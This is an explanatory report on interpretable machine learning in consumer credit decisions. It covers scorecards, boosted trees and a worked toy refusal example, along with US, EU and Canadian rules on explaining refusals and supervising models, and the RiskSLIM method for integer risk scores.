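# Interpretable machine learning in high-stakes financial decisions: model complexity, auditability and the cost of explanations at scale

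## How a credit model decides, and what it means to read or audit one

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models that people can understand, and consumer credit is one of its main applications. For several decades, lenders have used statistical models to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of past borrowers. The traditional model is a scorecard, a table that assigns a fixed number of points to each characteristic of the applicant, which are then added up. Some lenders have moved to machine learning, where a program searches the data for patterns and may produce a formula with thousands of terms. FinRegLab (2023), a US nonprofit that tests new technology in lending, reported that such models determine the outcome of applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small business owners every week.

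A lender that has to account for its decisions can restrict the model to a form that people can read, or it can build whatever predicts best and run a separate procedure afterwards to explain the results. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England write that the first approach loses some accuracy and the second takes extra work. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that restricting the model makes it less accurate, at least for the kind of orderly data that lenders hold.

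### From application to notice

A lender deciding on a credit card application has the form and the applicant's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. A scoring model turns information from that file into one number. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which came out of discussions with a working group of banks, lists what these models usually use: payment history, utilization (the share of available credit already in use), the age of the accounts, the mix of account types and recent applications for new credit.

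The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how a modeler builds a credit score from past accounts. It is a chapter of the credit card manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, and its text dates from March 2007. The modeler sorts past accounts into good and bad, where bad commonly means a payment 90 days late or a debt that the bank has written off. A sample normally has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeler has to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid, because lending to them to find out would cost too much. The modeler then narrows the candidate characteristics, which may number in the hundreds, to a much smaller group that predicts well.

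A lender needs a cutoff to turn a credit score into a decision. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves applicants who score 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and reviews those in between further. Setting the cutoff is a commercial choice, because a looser one brings in more customers and more losses, and the lender can move it without changing the model. Many lenders also apply fixed rules or human judgment alongside the score, so an explanation of the model alone can miss the real reason for a refusal.

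If the lender denies the application, US law requires an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Its letter for scored applications explains that the applicant did not earn enough points and lists four reasons, including "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience". The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, but the lender need not describe how or why they counted. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding "too short".

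### Log odds, AUC and boosted trees

Most credit scores are sums on a log-odds scale. A default probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is about -1.4. Zero means a probability of 50 percent, and negative numbers mean lower probabilities. A log-odds score f corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^-f). The scale suits addition because a fixed step always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1.2 raises a 5 percent risk to about 15 percent, and a 50 percent risk to about 77 percent.

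The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 1 to every borrower's log odds would leave the AUC unchanged but distort every predicted probability. Lenders therefore also need calibration, which converts scores into actual default rates.

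Boosted trees are the main machine-learning method in the evidence on lending. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) describes XGBoost, a program that builds them, as one of the most popular techniques for underwriting. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is utilization above 80 percent? was there a late payment in the past year?) with a number at the end of each branch. One small tree predicts poorly, so the program fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on for hundreds of trees. An applicant's score is the sum of the numbers from all of them. Anyone can follow a single tree, but the full model is hard to follow because it combines hundreds of them, and because a late payment may count for more for people with high utilization than for everyone else.

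### A refused applicant

A toy score reproduces that behavior at a size that allows checking by hand. Let U, L and Y equal 1 for an applicant with high card utilization, a recent late payment and a young credit file, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lender's boosted trees behave like this formula for the log odds of default:

f = -3.0 + 0.9U + 1.2L + 0.5Y + 0.8UL

The lender refuses an application when f is above -1.5, which corresponds to a default probability of about 18 percent. (A higher f means higher risk, the reverse of the 300-to-850 consumer scores.) The applicant has all three marks, so f = -3.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.4. The odds of default are about 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 60 percent, so the lender refuses the application.

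With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight possible applicants:

| Marks | f | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -3.0 | 5% | Approve |
| Y | -2.5 | 8% | Approve |
| U | -2.1 | 11% | Approve |
| L | -1.8 | 14% | Approve |
| U, Y | -1.6 | 17% | Approve |
| L, Y | -1.3 | 21% | Refuse |
| U, L | -0.1 | 48% | Refuse |
| U, L, Y | 0.4 | 60% | Refuse |

The last term of the formula is the main difficulty in ranking the reasons for the refusal. High utilization alone adds 0.9 and a late payment alone adds 1.2, but together they add 2.9. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the extra 0.8 between them, so anyone ranking the reasons has to choose a split.

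### Who is asking

The refused applicant wants to understand one decision. The FCA and Bank of England staff expected even a sophisticated borrower to prefer a short summary of what drove the decision and what would have to change next time. In the toy case, paying down the card would leave f at -1.3, still a refusal, while the same applicant without the late payment would be narrowly approved at -1.6. An overall ranking of what matters in the model would not have told the applicant this. Similarly, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, found that the key drivers of a machine-learning model of mortgage defaults were unsurprising overall, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but that the explanations varied significantly between groups of loans.

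Helping applicants improve their scores can make the scores less useful. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their scores without changing their ability to repay.

The bank's validator has to judge the model as a whole, including how it will treat future applicants. Validation is a review independent of the developers, and the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides it into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers went on to do, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as customers and markets change. Much of the work in these two parts can be done with scores and repayment records alone. The third part, conceptual soundness, is a judgment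 on the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, and it requires more information than those records provide. A validator of the toy score would want to know that the 0.8 exists, and whether it reflects how people fall into trouble or an accident of the sample. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical option when checking the model's theory is less practical.

According to the FDIC manual, government examiners test a bank's model validation by reviewing selected parts of it, rather than validating the models themselves. Some of their checks, such as whether delinquency rises steadily from the safest score band to the riskiest, do not require looking inside the model. Mostly they need documentation good enough for someone who did not build the model to follow the choices behind it.

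Outside lending, the person asking for an explanation is often not the customer. US institutions adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago, well before most of them considered it for underwriting. A fraud model may have to score a payment while the customer waits, and the explanation usually goes to an analyst. A money-laundering alert goes to an investigator, and the bank generally keeps it from the customer. Insurance models often set a price in cases where a lender would refuse the applicant, and the CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) raises the worry that inputs such as zip codes stand in for ethnicity or social class. Lending probably has the most evidence because the law has long required lenders to give reasons and because a loan's outcome eventually shows whether the prediction was right, whereas few money-laundering alerts are ever resolved so clearly.

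### Reading a model and explaining one

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, so nobody needs a second model to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is built. The distinction owes most to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which defines an interpretable model more loosely, as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the field. That definition covers a spectrum of models, including a boosted-tree model with a monotone constraint, such as a rule that estimated risk may never fall as late payments rise, although nobody could read such a model from end to end.

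Rudin describes an explanation, in the sense most people in the field use, as a second model that copies most of the first model's behavior. If it copied everything, the lender could discard the original. The toy score shows how much a copy can leave out. Every refusal in the table involves a late payment and at least one other mark, so one rule reproduces all eight decisions: refuse anyone with a recent late payment who also has high utilization or a young file. But that rule treats a 21 percent risk the same as a 60 percent risk, and it omits the 0.8.

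Lipton's complaint was that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered at least three properties:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The toy score passes easily.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. This fails when the inputs are obscure, however simple the formula. Even plain weights can mislead, since the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age.
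- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method, for example well enough to prove that it converges on a unique answer. Linear models have this property and modern neural networks do not.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with several hundred engineered ratios has a transparent training process but is too large to work through by hand. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree or long enough rule list could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still sort models by these three properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does so, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

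Lipton also grouped post-hoc explanations into text, pictures, comparisons with similar cases, and local explanations, which apply only to one case and others close to it. The reasons in a refusal letter come closest to the local kind. A lender can use post-hoc explanations without losing accuracy, because the model doesn't change. But someone may tune the explanations, deliberately or not, until they satisfy the reader, and end up with reasons that sound plausible but mislead.

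### Access and volume

A simple model can still be closed to inspection. Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to understand and for functions that their owners keep secret, and the FDIC manual describes the details of credit bureau scores as largely confidential. Auditability is the degree to which someone outside the development team can check claims about a model with the access they have. An auditor who could submit invented applicants to the toy lender and see their scores would recover the entire formula in eight tries. If the auditor saw only the decisions, they would recover the one-sentence rule but not the 0.8. Real models have too many possible applicants for an auditor to try them all.

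Banks can also be outsiders in this sense. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that a bank might not receive the code, data or method behind a model it buys. The vendor typically supplies a validation report from an independent party instead. The FDIC says a bank can rely on such a report only if it is detailed enough for the bank to judge the review's scope and how the vendor responded to the findings.

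Scalability, meaning whether a method still works at production volume, depends on both computing and staff time. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications. If each explanation takes one second to compute, a single processor needs about 28 hours to produce them all, and several processors need less. One person checking each explanation for a minute would need nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also considered the reader's time in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, noting that some users have to grasp an explanation at once, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Staff and money also limit which lenders can use these models. FinRegLab found that uncertainty about regulation, compliance and technical work had affected adoption most among small and mid-sized banks.

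### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people want interpretability when they cannot fully specify their goals. A bank can measure how well a model predicts default, but it cannot list in advance everything that might make the model discriminatory, so it wants to see how the model reaches its decisions. They also thought researchers were judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

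In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, real users perform the real task. For credit, researchers could give validators a model with a planted error and compare how many find it with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline. These experiments directly test whether an explanation serves its purpose, but they are slow and expert time is expensive.

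Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers might try to predict the model's output from an explanation and an applicant's details, or to name a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Lay volunteers are cheaper and easier to find than bank validators, but predicting a score is not the same skill as catching a bad model.

Functionally grounded evaluation compares methods without human subjects, using a measurable stand-in for clarity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of inputs in a formula. It takes almost no effort to run on a million applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated, because without such experiments, a tree's depth is no evidence that a loan officer can follow it.

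## What the law and bank supervisors require

US law lets lenders choose their credit models but regulates what they tell applicants they refuse. Bank supervisors examine the models themselves, but the guidance they use is not binding. European law gives applicants wider rights to an explanation, some of which took effect only in November 2026.

### Specific reasons for a refusal

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to give applicants a right to reasons for adverse credit decisions. *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, in the U.S. Code, entitles them to a statement of "the specific reasons" for an adverse action. An adverse action can be a refusal, a cancelled account, worse terms on an existing account or an offer of substantially less credit than the applicant requested. Some cases are exempt, such as when a lender refuses further credit on an existing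 account to a borrower who has fallen behind on payments.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which is binding. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the notice mentions only the right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to supply them. A lender that approves applications in seconds can therefore compute the reasons for its refusals overnight. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get the reasons only if they ask in writing.

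When a lender explains a refusal, it cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. If the refusal came from a scoring system, the CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, require the lender to give reasons that the system actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, for example, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

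The toy lender could do this easily by listing high card utilization, a recent late payment and a short credit history, all of which raised the applicant's score. It could not list low income, because the model never used it. It would not have to mention the extra 0.8 that utilization and the late payment add when they occur together, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. Choosing reasons is harder with a model that uses hundreds of inputs, because the lender has to pick about four and be sure they are the right ones. The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with average points, so they suit a scorecard better than boosted trees. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

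The comments also cover lenders that combine a score with fixed rules or human judgment:

- If the applicant passes the score and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors.
- If the score falls in a gray band and the officer refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both.
- If a fixed rule triggers an automatic denial, for example because of a past bankruptcy, the notice must name that factor.

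A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to anyone who uses a credit bureau's report against a consumer, including landlords, insurers and employers. A lender that used a credit score in the decision must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Those factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's model. The CFPB therefore does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

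These rules require faithful explanations, meaning ones that accurately represent what the model does for a given applicant. A boosted-tree model is legal if the lender can produce faithful reasons for its decisions. The applicant has no right to see the model or to learn what would have changed the decision.

### Two circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed how these rules apply to machine learning in two circulars written for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders that cannot identify the reasons for a refusal because their models are too complex. In the agency's view, such a lender must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, and it may not use a model that prevents it from doing so. A creditor's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defense. In a footnote, the agency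 wrote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The footnote mattered to any lender choosing between an interpretable model and a complex one with post-hoc explanations, because Regulation B's section on notices never mentions such explanations.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that explain a credit decision by ticking the nearest item on the agency's sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop or the goods. The CFPB thought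 specificity mattered most when a model used data from outside the credit file, because consumers would not guess that such data counted.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought explained that the agency would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. He added that the agency was cutting back its enforcement and that no one had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was generally not binding. Vought also objected that much of the guidance went beyond the statutes, but his examples concerned fees for account information and advances on wages. The notice contains no specific objection to either circular on credit models, and it describes the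 withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

The duty to give specific reasons survives because it never depended on the CFPB's circulars, which the agency said imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Congress wrote the duty into the act, and the requirement of accuracy comes from the official comments on Regulation B, which remain in place. The rule against ticking the nearest reason comes from the comments on the sample forms. Lenders no longer have the circulars' worked examples, however, and their lawyers now have to infer a duty to validate post-hoc explanations from the general requirement of accuracy. The larger change may be in enforcement, because the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to areas where a statute requires it, which leaves more to the states and other federal agencies.

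### Discrimination without intent

Regulation B also changed in 2026, in a part that concerns outcomes rather than explanations. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral as written but disadvantages a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, more than others. Since 1977 the regulation had endorsed an "effects test", under which such a practice could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by pointing to a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would meet equally well. This gave lenders using credit models a reason to compare approval rates between groups and to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Anyone with the decisions and the applicants' group membership can compare approval rates without examining the model.

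The CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. The agency's summary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* states that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability and that the amendments bring the regulation into line with the statute. A neutral input can still be illegal if the lender uses it as a proxy for a protected characteristic to intentionally help or harm a group. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organization, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that courts, regulators and Congress had consistently accepted disparate-impact claims for 50 years. It also confirms that the rule did not change the section on adverse action notices.

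For federal claims under this act, the change probably makes approval rates less important as evidence and the developers' records more so. An outsider who has to prove intent needs to know why someone chose an input, and neither the scores nor the reasons listed in a refusal letter would show that.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts could reject the CFPB's reading of the act. Meanwhile, disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision, and for other loans under some state laws.

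The Massachusetts attorney general had already acted against a student lender, announcing a $2.5 million settlement on July 10, 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, the case arose partly from the lender's use of AI models that risked hurting Black, Hispanic and non-citizen customers more than others. Because the settlement was not a court ruling, it did not establish how lenders must test their models. Still, Steptoe expects the federal rule to shift legal risk toward state enforcement and private lawsuits rather than remove it.

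Outsiders will also have less data on small business lending. In a separate rule of May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped denial reasons and prices from the data lenders must report on small business loan applications.

### What bank supervisors look for

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, oversee how US banks manage their models. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

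The agencies expect the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely on many models or unusually complex ones. They wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank whose model produces inaccurate adverse action notices could therefore still face action over the notices.

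Complexity raises what the agencies call a model's inherent risk. They recommend closer review for riskier models, and for models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. A boosted-tree model for credit cards would usually deserve more scrutiny than a scorecard used for the same purpose, and the extra review takes staff time. But the agencies do not tell banks to prefer the simpler model.

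Under the guidance, a bank can assess a model's conceptual soundness through interpretability measures or a comparison with other models instead of examining its theory. This suits machine learning models, which find patterns in data and may have little theory to examine. However, the guidance does not define an interpretability measure or specify how accurate one must be. A bank could offer a readable additive formula or an untested post-hoc ranking of inputs as evidence, and the validator would have to distinguish between them without criteria from the guidance.

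The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to decide on suitable controls. The guidance still covers boosted trees and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but it would not cover a language model that helps decide on loans. The OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

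The OCC addressed part of this gap on November 4, 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general. The bulletin introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarized it in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use, alongside the effect on customers, whether staff can reverse a decision and how much the system does by itself.

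Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework leaves refusals unexplained. The OCC says the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. It also leaves their existing legal obligations unchanged, as Morrison Foerster noted, so a bank that refuses credit with the help of AI must still give the applicant specific reasons under Regulation B. The objection is stronger when applied to supervision, because an examiner can follow the whole framework without testing whether the reasons in a bank's notices match its model.

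### Europe and Canada

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. This left a possible gap in lending, because a credit bureau often calculates the score while a lender makes the decision. The bureau could say that it had made no decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked.

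On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In that case, the credit bureau must follow the rules for automated decisions, including the duty to explain. The ruling concerned the German bureau SCHUFA. A borrower who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA arrived at the score, and the company gave a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

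A second ruling, on February 27, 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

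If the toy lender operated in Austria, sending the applicant the formula would let an expert check everything, but most applicants could not use it. The lender would come much closer to what the court described by explaining that it would narrowly have approved the same application without the late payment. A US notice can list the late payment without that explanation. An interpretable model therefore helps a lender write the explanation the European ruling requires, but publishing the model does not by itself satisfy the duty.

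The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply through national law from November 20, 2026, adds a right to deal with a person. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation, express a view and ask for a review of the decision. The right applies even when the decision was only partly automated. It could be expensive at scale, because each request takes the time of someone who understands the assessment well enough to discuss it.

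The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Developers will then have to keep technical documentation and design each system to log its operation automatically and to let the lender's staff interpret its output and oversee it. These duties mainly serve the lender and the authorities. The act does not prescribe a type of model, so a lender could meet the requirements with a complex model and good explanations.

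Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has taken a broader approach than the US agencies in Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions are to rate the risk of each model and match the depth of their review and documentation to that rating. Like SR 26-2, the guideline is meant for people who judge the model as a whole, and it does not give refused applicants a new right to reasons for the decision.

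| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | Person served | Property demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons (Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B) | Binding | Refused applicant | Faithfulness to the factors actually scored |
| Key factors behind a credit score (Fair Credit Reporting Act) | Binding | Consumer whose credit score counted against them | Accurate account of what lowered the score |
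| Disparate impact | Gone from Regulation B; remains for mortgages and under some state laws | Members of protected groups | Outcomes that someone can compare between groups |
| SR 26-2 | Non-binding | Bank's validator | Conceptual soundness, with interpretability measures as possible evidence |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Non-binding | Bank examiner | Explainability, as one factor in rating risk |
| EU data-protection rulings | Binding | Person whose data produced the score | Intelligible explanation, possibly counterfactual |
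| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Application date of November 20, 2026, through national laws | Consumer applying for credit | Comprehensible explanation and human review |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Due December 2, 2027 | Lender's staff and authorities | Output that staff can interpret, with documentation and records |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Takes effect May 1, 2027 | Institution's reviewers and supervisor | Documentation and review in proportion to risk |

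## Models that can be read in full

A lender that uses an interpretable model doesn't have to validate post-hoc explanations. Most interpretable credit models are scorecards, short lists of whole-number points or rules, or sums of curves.

### Scorecards

A modeler building a scorecard first divides each input into ranges, or bins. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) does this with a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, some of whom fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. By common practice, each bin holds at least 5 percent of the borrowers, including some who defaulted and some who did not. Missing values get their own bin.

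The modeler then replaces each bin with its weight of evidence, a number that measures how far borrowers in that bin differ from the average borrower. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) gives the formula in counts:

WoE = ln[(g/G) / (b/B)]

Here g and b are the numbers of good and bad borrowers in the bin, and G and B are the totals for the whole sample. In Poretschkin's training data, the highest income bin holds 13.7 percent of the good borrowers and 8.7 percent of the bad ones. The ratio of these shares is about 1.56, and its logarithm is 0.45. A value of zero means the bin has the population's average risk (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, 2025). Positive values here mean safer borrowers, but some authors put the bad borrowers in the numerator, which reverses the sign.

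Poretschkin's first attempt at binning monthly income, with bins of roughly equal size, gave these values:

| Monthly income | Default rate | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 5.48% | 0.21 |
| Up to 2,692 | 8.80% | -0.30 |
| 2,692 to 4,000 | 9.12% | -0.34 |
| 4,000 to 5,382 | 7.77% | -0.16 |
| 5,382 to 7,059 | 6.39% | 0.05 |
| 7,059 to 9,900 | 5.38% | 0.23 |
| 9,900 and above | 4.38% | 0.45 |

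Borrowers in the lowest income bin defaulted slightly less often than those in the next bin up. Modelers usually want risk to move in one direction across the bins, so they shift the boundaries until it does. They can set the boundaries by hand or with a small decision tree.

Logistic regression then finds one coefficient for each characteristic. It multiplies each weight of evidence by its coefficient and adds the results to get log odds. It picks the coefficients that make the observed defaults and repayments most probable, a criterion that penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. If the characteristics carried entirely separate information, every coefficient would have a size of 1 and the modeler could just add the weights of evidence. Late payments and high utilization overlap as signs of financial trouble, so their coefficients usually come out smaller.

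The last step turns log odds into points. Poretschkin uses the convention that 20 points double the odds of repayment. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the log odds, so one unit of log odds is worth 20/0.693, or about 28.9 points. Applied to the toy score without its interaction term, and with 600 points standing for even odds, this gives a complete scorecard:

| Item | Log odds of default | Points |
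|---|---|---|
| Starting score | -3.0 | 687 |
| High card utilization | +0.9 | -26 |
| Recent late payment | +1.2 | -35 |
| Young credit file | +0.5 | -14 |

The refused applicant has all three marks and scores 687 - 26 - 35 - 14 = 612. The lender's cutoff of -1.5 in log odds becomes about 643 points, so the application is still refused. Ranked by points lost, the reasons are the late payment (35), utilization (26) and the young file (14). Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, which *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) counts as a feature of the traditional format.

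A reader can also compare characteristics quickly. In an example scorecard from Poretschkin's paper, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, and one with two or more gets -29. That 37-point difference multiplies the odds of default by about 3.6. The lowest and highest income bins differ by only 9 points.

Dropping the extra 0.8 for applicants who have both high utilization and a late payment makes the toy scorecard easier to read but less accurate. All eight decisions happen to stay the same, although the refused applicant's estimated default risk falls from 60 percent to 40 percent. A modeler would refit the other coefficients, which would recover some of the difference. A lender that only approves or refuses applicants might not notice the change, but one that sets interest rates from the score would undercharge its riskiest customers.

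The modeler can fix this by adding a line to the scorecard that deducts another 23 points from anyone with both marks. Choosing which line to add is hard because 30 characteristics make 435 pairs. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes a method that automates the search. The method fits decision trees with one or two splits, turns each into a yes-or-no input, and runs a logistic regression that penalizes large or numerous coefficients.

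A related weakness of weight of evidence is that it scores each variable without considering the rest of the file. For example, 85 percent utilization gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives this example and proposes a version that takes the rest of the file into account. Bins also create jumps in the score. In Poretschkin's example, an applicant who earns 5,001 a month gets three points more than one who earns 5,000.

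How the modeler sets the bins may determine whether the EU's AI Act applies to a scorecard. The Act covers systems with a capability to infer, and Poretschkin argues that a logistic regression on hand-made bins may fall outside that definition because the data only determine the coefficients. If a decision tree makes the bins, the data also determine part of the model's structure, so the case for calling it AI is stronger. The European Commission's guidelines are too ambiguous to settle the matter. Poretschkin built a scorecard with each method and got almost the same points for some characteristics, so two lenders could give applicants nearly identical scores under different legal duties.

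### Short integer scores

Doctors and parole boards have long used scores short enough to memorize. The CHADS2 score for stroke risk, for example, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A panel of experts chose those points. A computer can instead search for the short score that best fits the data, but this is a hard problem.

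The simple approach is to fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients to integers. In the toy score, 0.9 and 1.2 both round to 1, so a late payment no longer counts more than high utilization, and 0.5 becomes either 0 or 1. Rounding also gives no way to tell whether another set of small integers would fit better.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, built a method called RiskSLIM that searches for the best integers directly. It minimizes

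average logistic loss + C × (number of inputs used)

subject to every coefficient being a whole number in a fixed range, such as -5 to 5. The loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. The constant C sets the price of an input: the search drops an input if doing so raises the loss by less than C. A lender can add hard rules, such as using between five and ten inputs, or never using two particular inputs together.

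Twenty inputs with eleven allowed values each make about 7 × 10^20 possible scores, too many to try. RiskSLIM gets around this by exploiting the shape of the loss, which is a smooth bowl when the coefficients can take any value. It works roughly as follows:

1. Replace the bowl with a few flat planes that touch it from below. These are much cheaper to evaluate than the loss on every borrower.
2. Find the best coefficients under this approximation within one region of the search space. The result is a lower bound on what any score in the region could achieve.
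3. If the coefficients are whole numbers, compute the true loss and add another plane at that point to tighten the approximation. If they are fractions, split the region in two.
4. Discard any region whose lower bound is worse than the best score found so far, and repeat.

When the lower bound meets the best score found, the program has proved that no better score exists under those rules. If the best possible ten-input score performs badly, a validator can then attribute the problem to the limit of ten inputs rather than to the search. However, the proof applies only to the training data, and new customers may differ.

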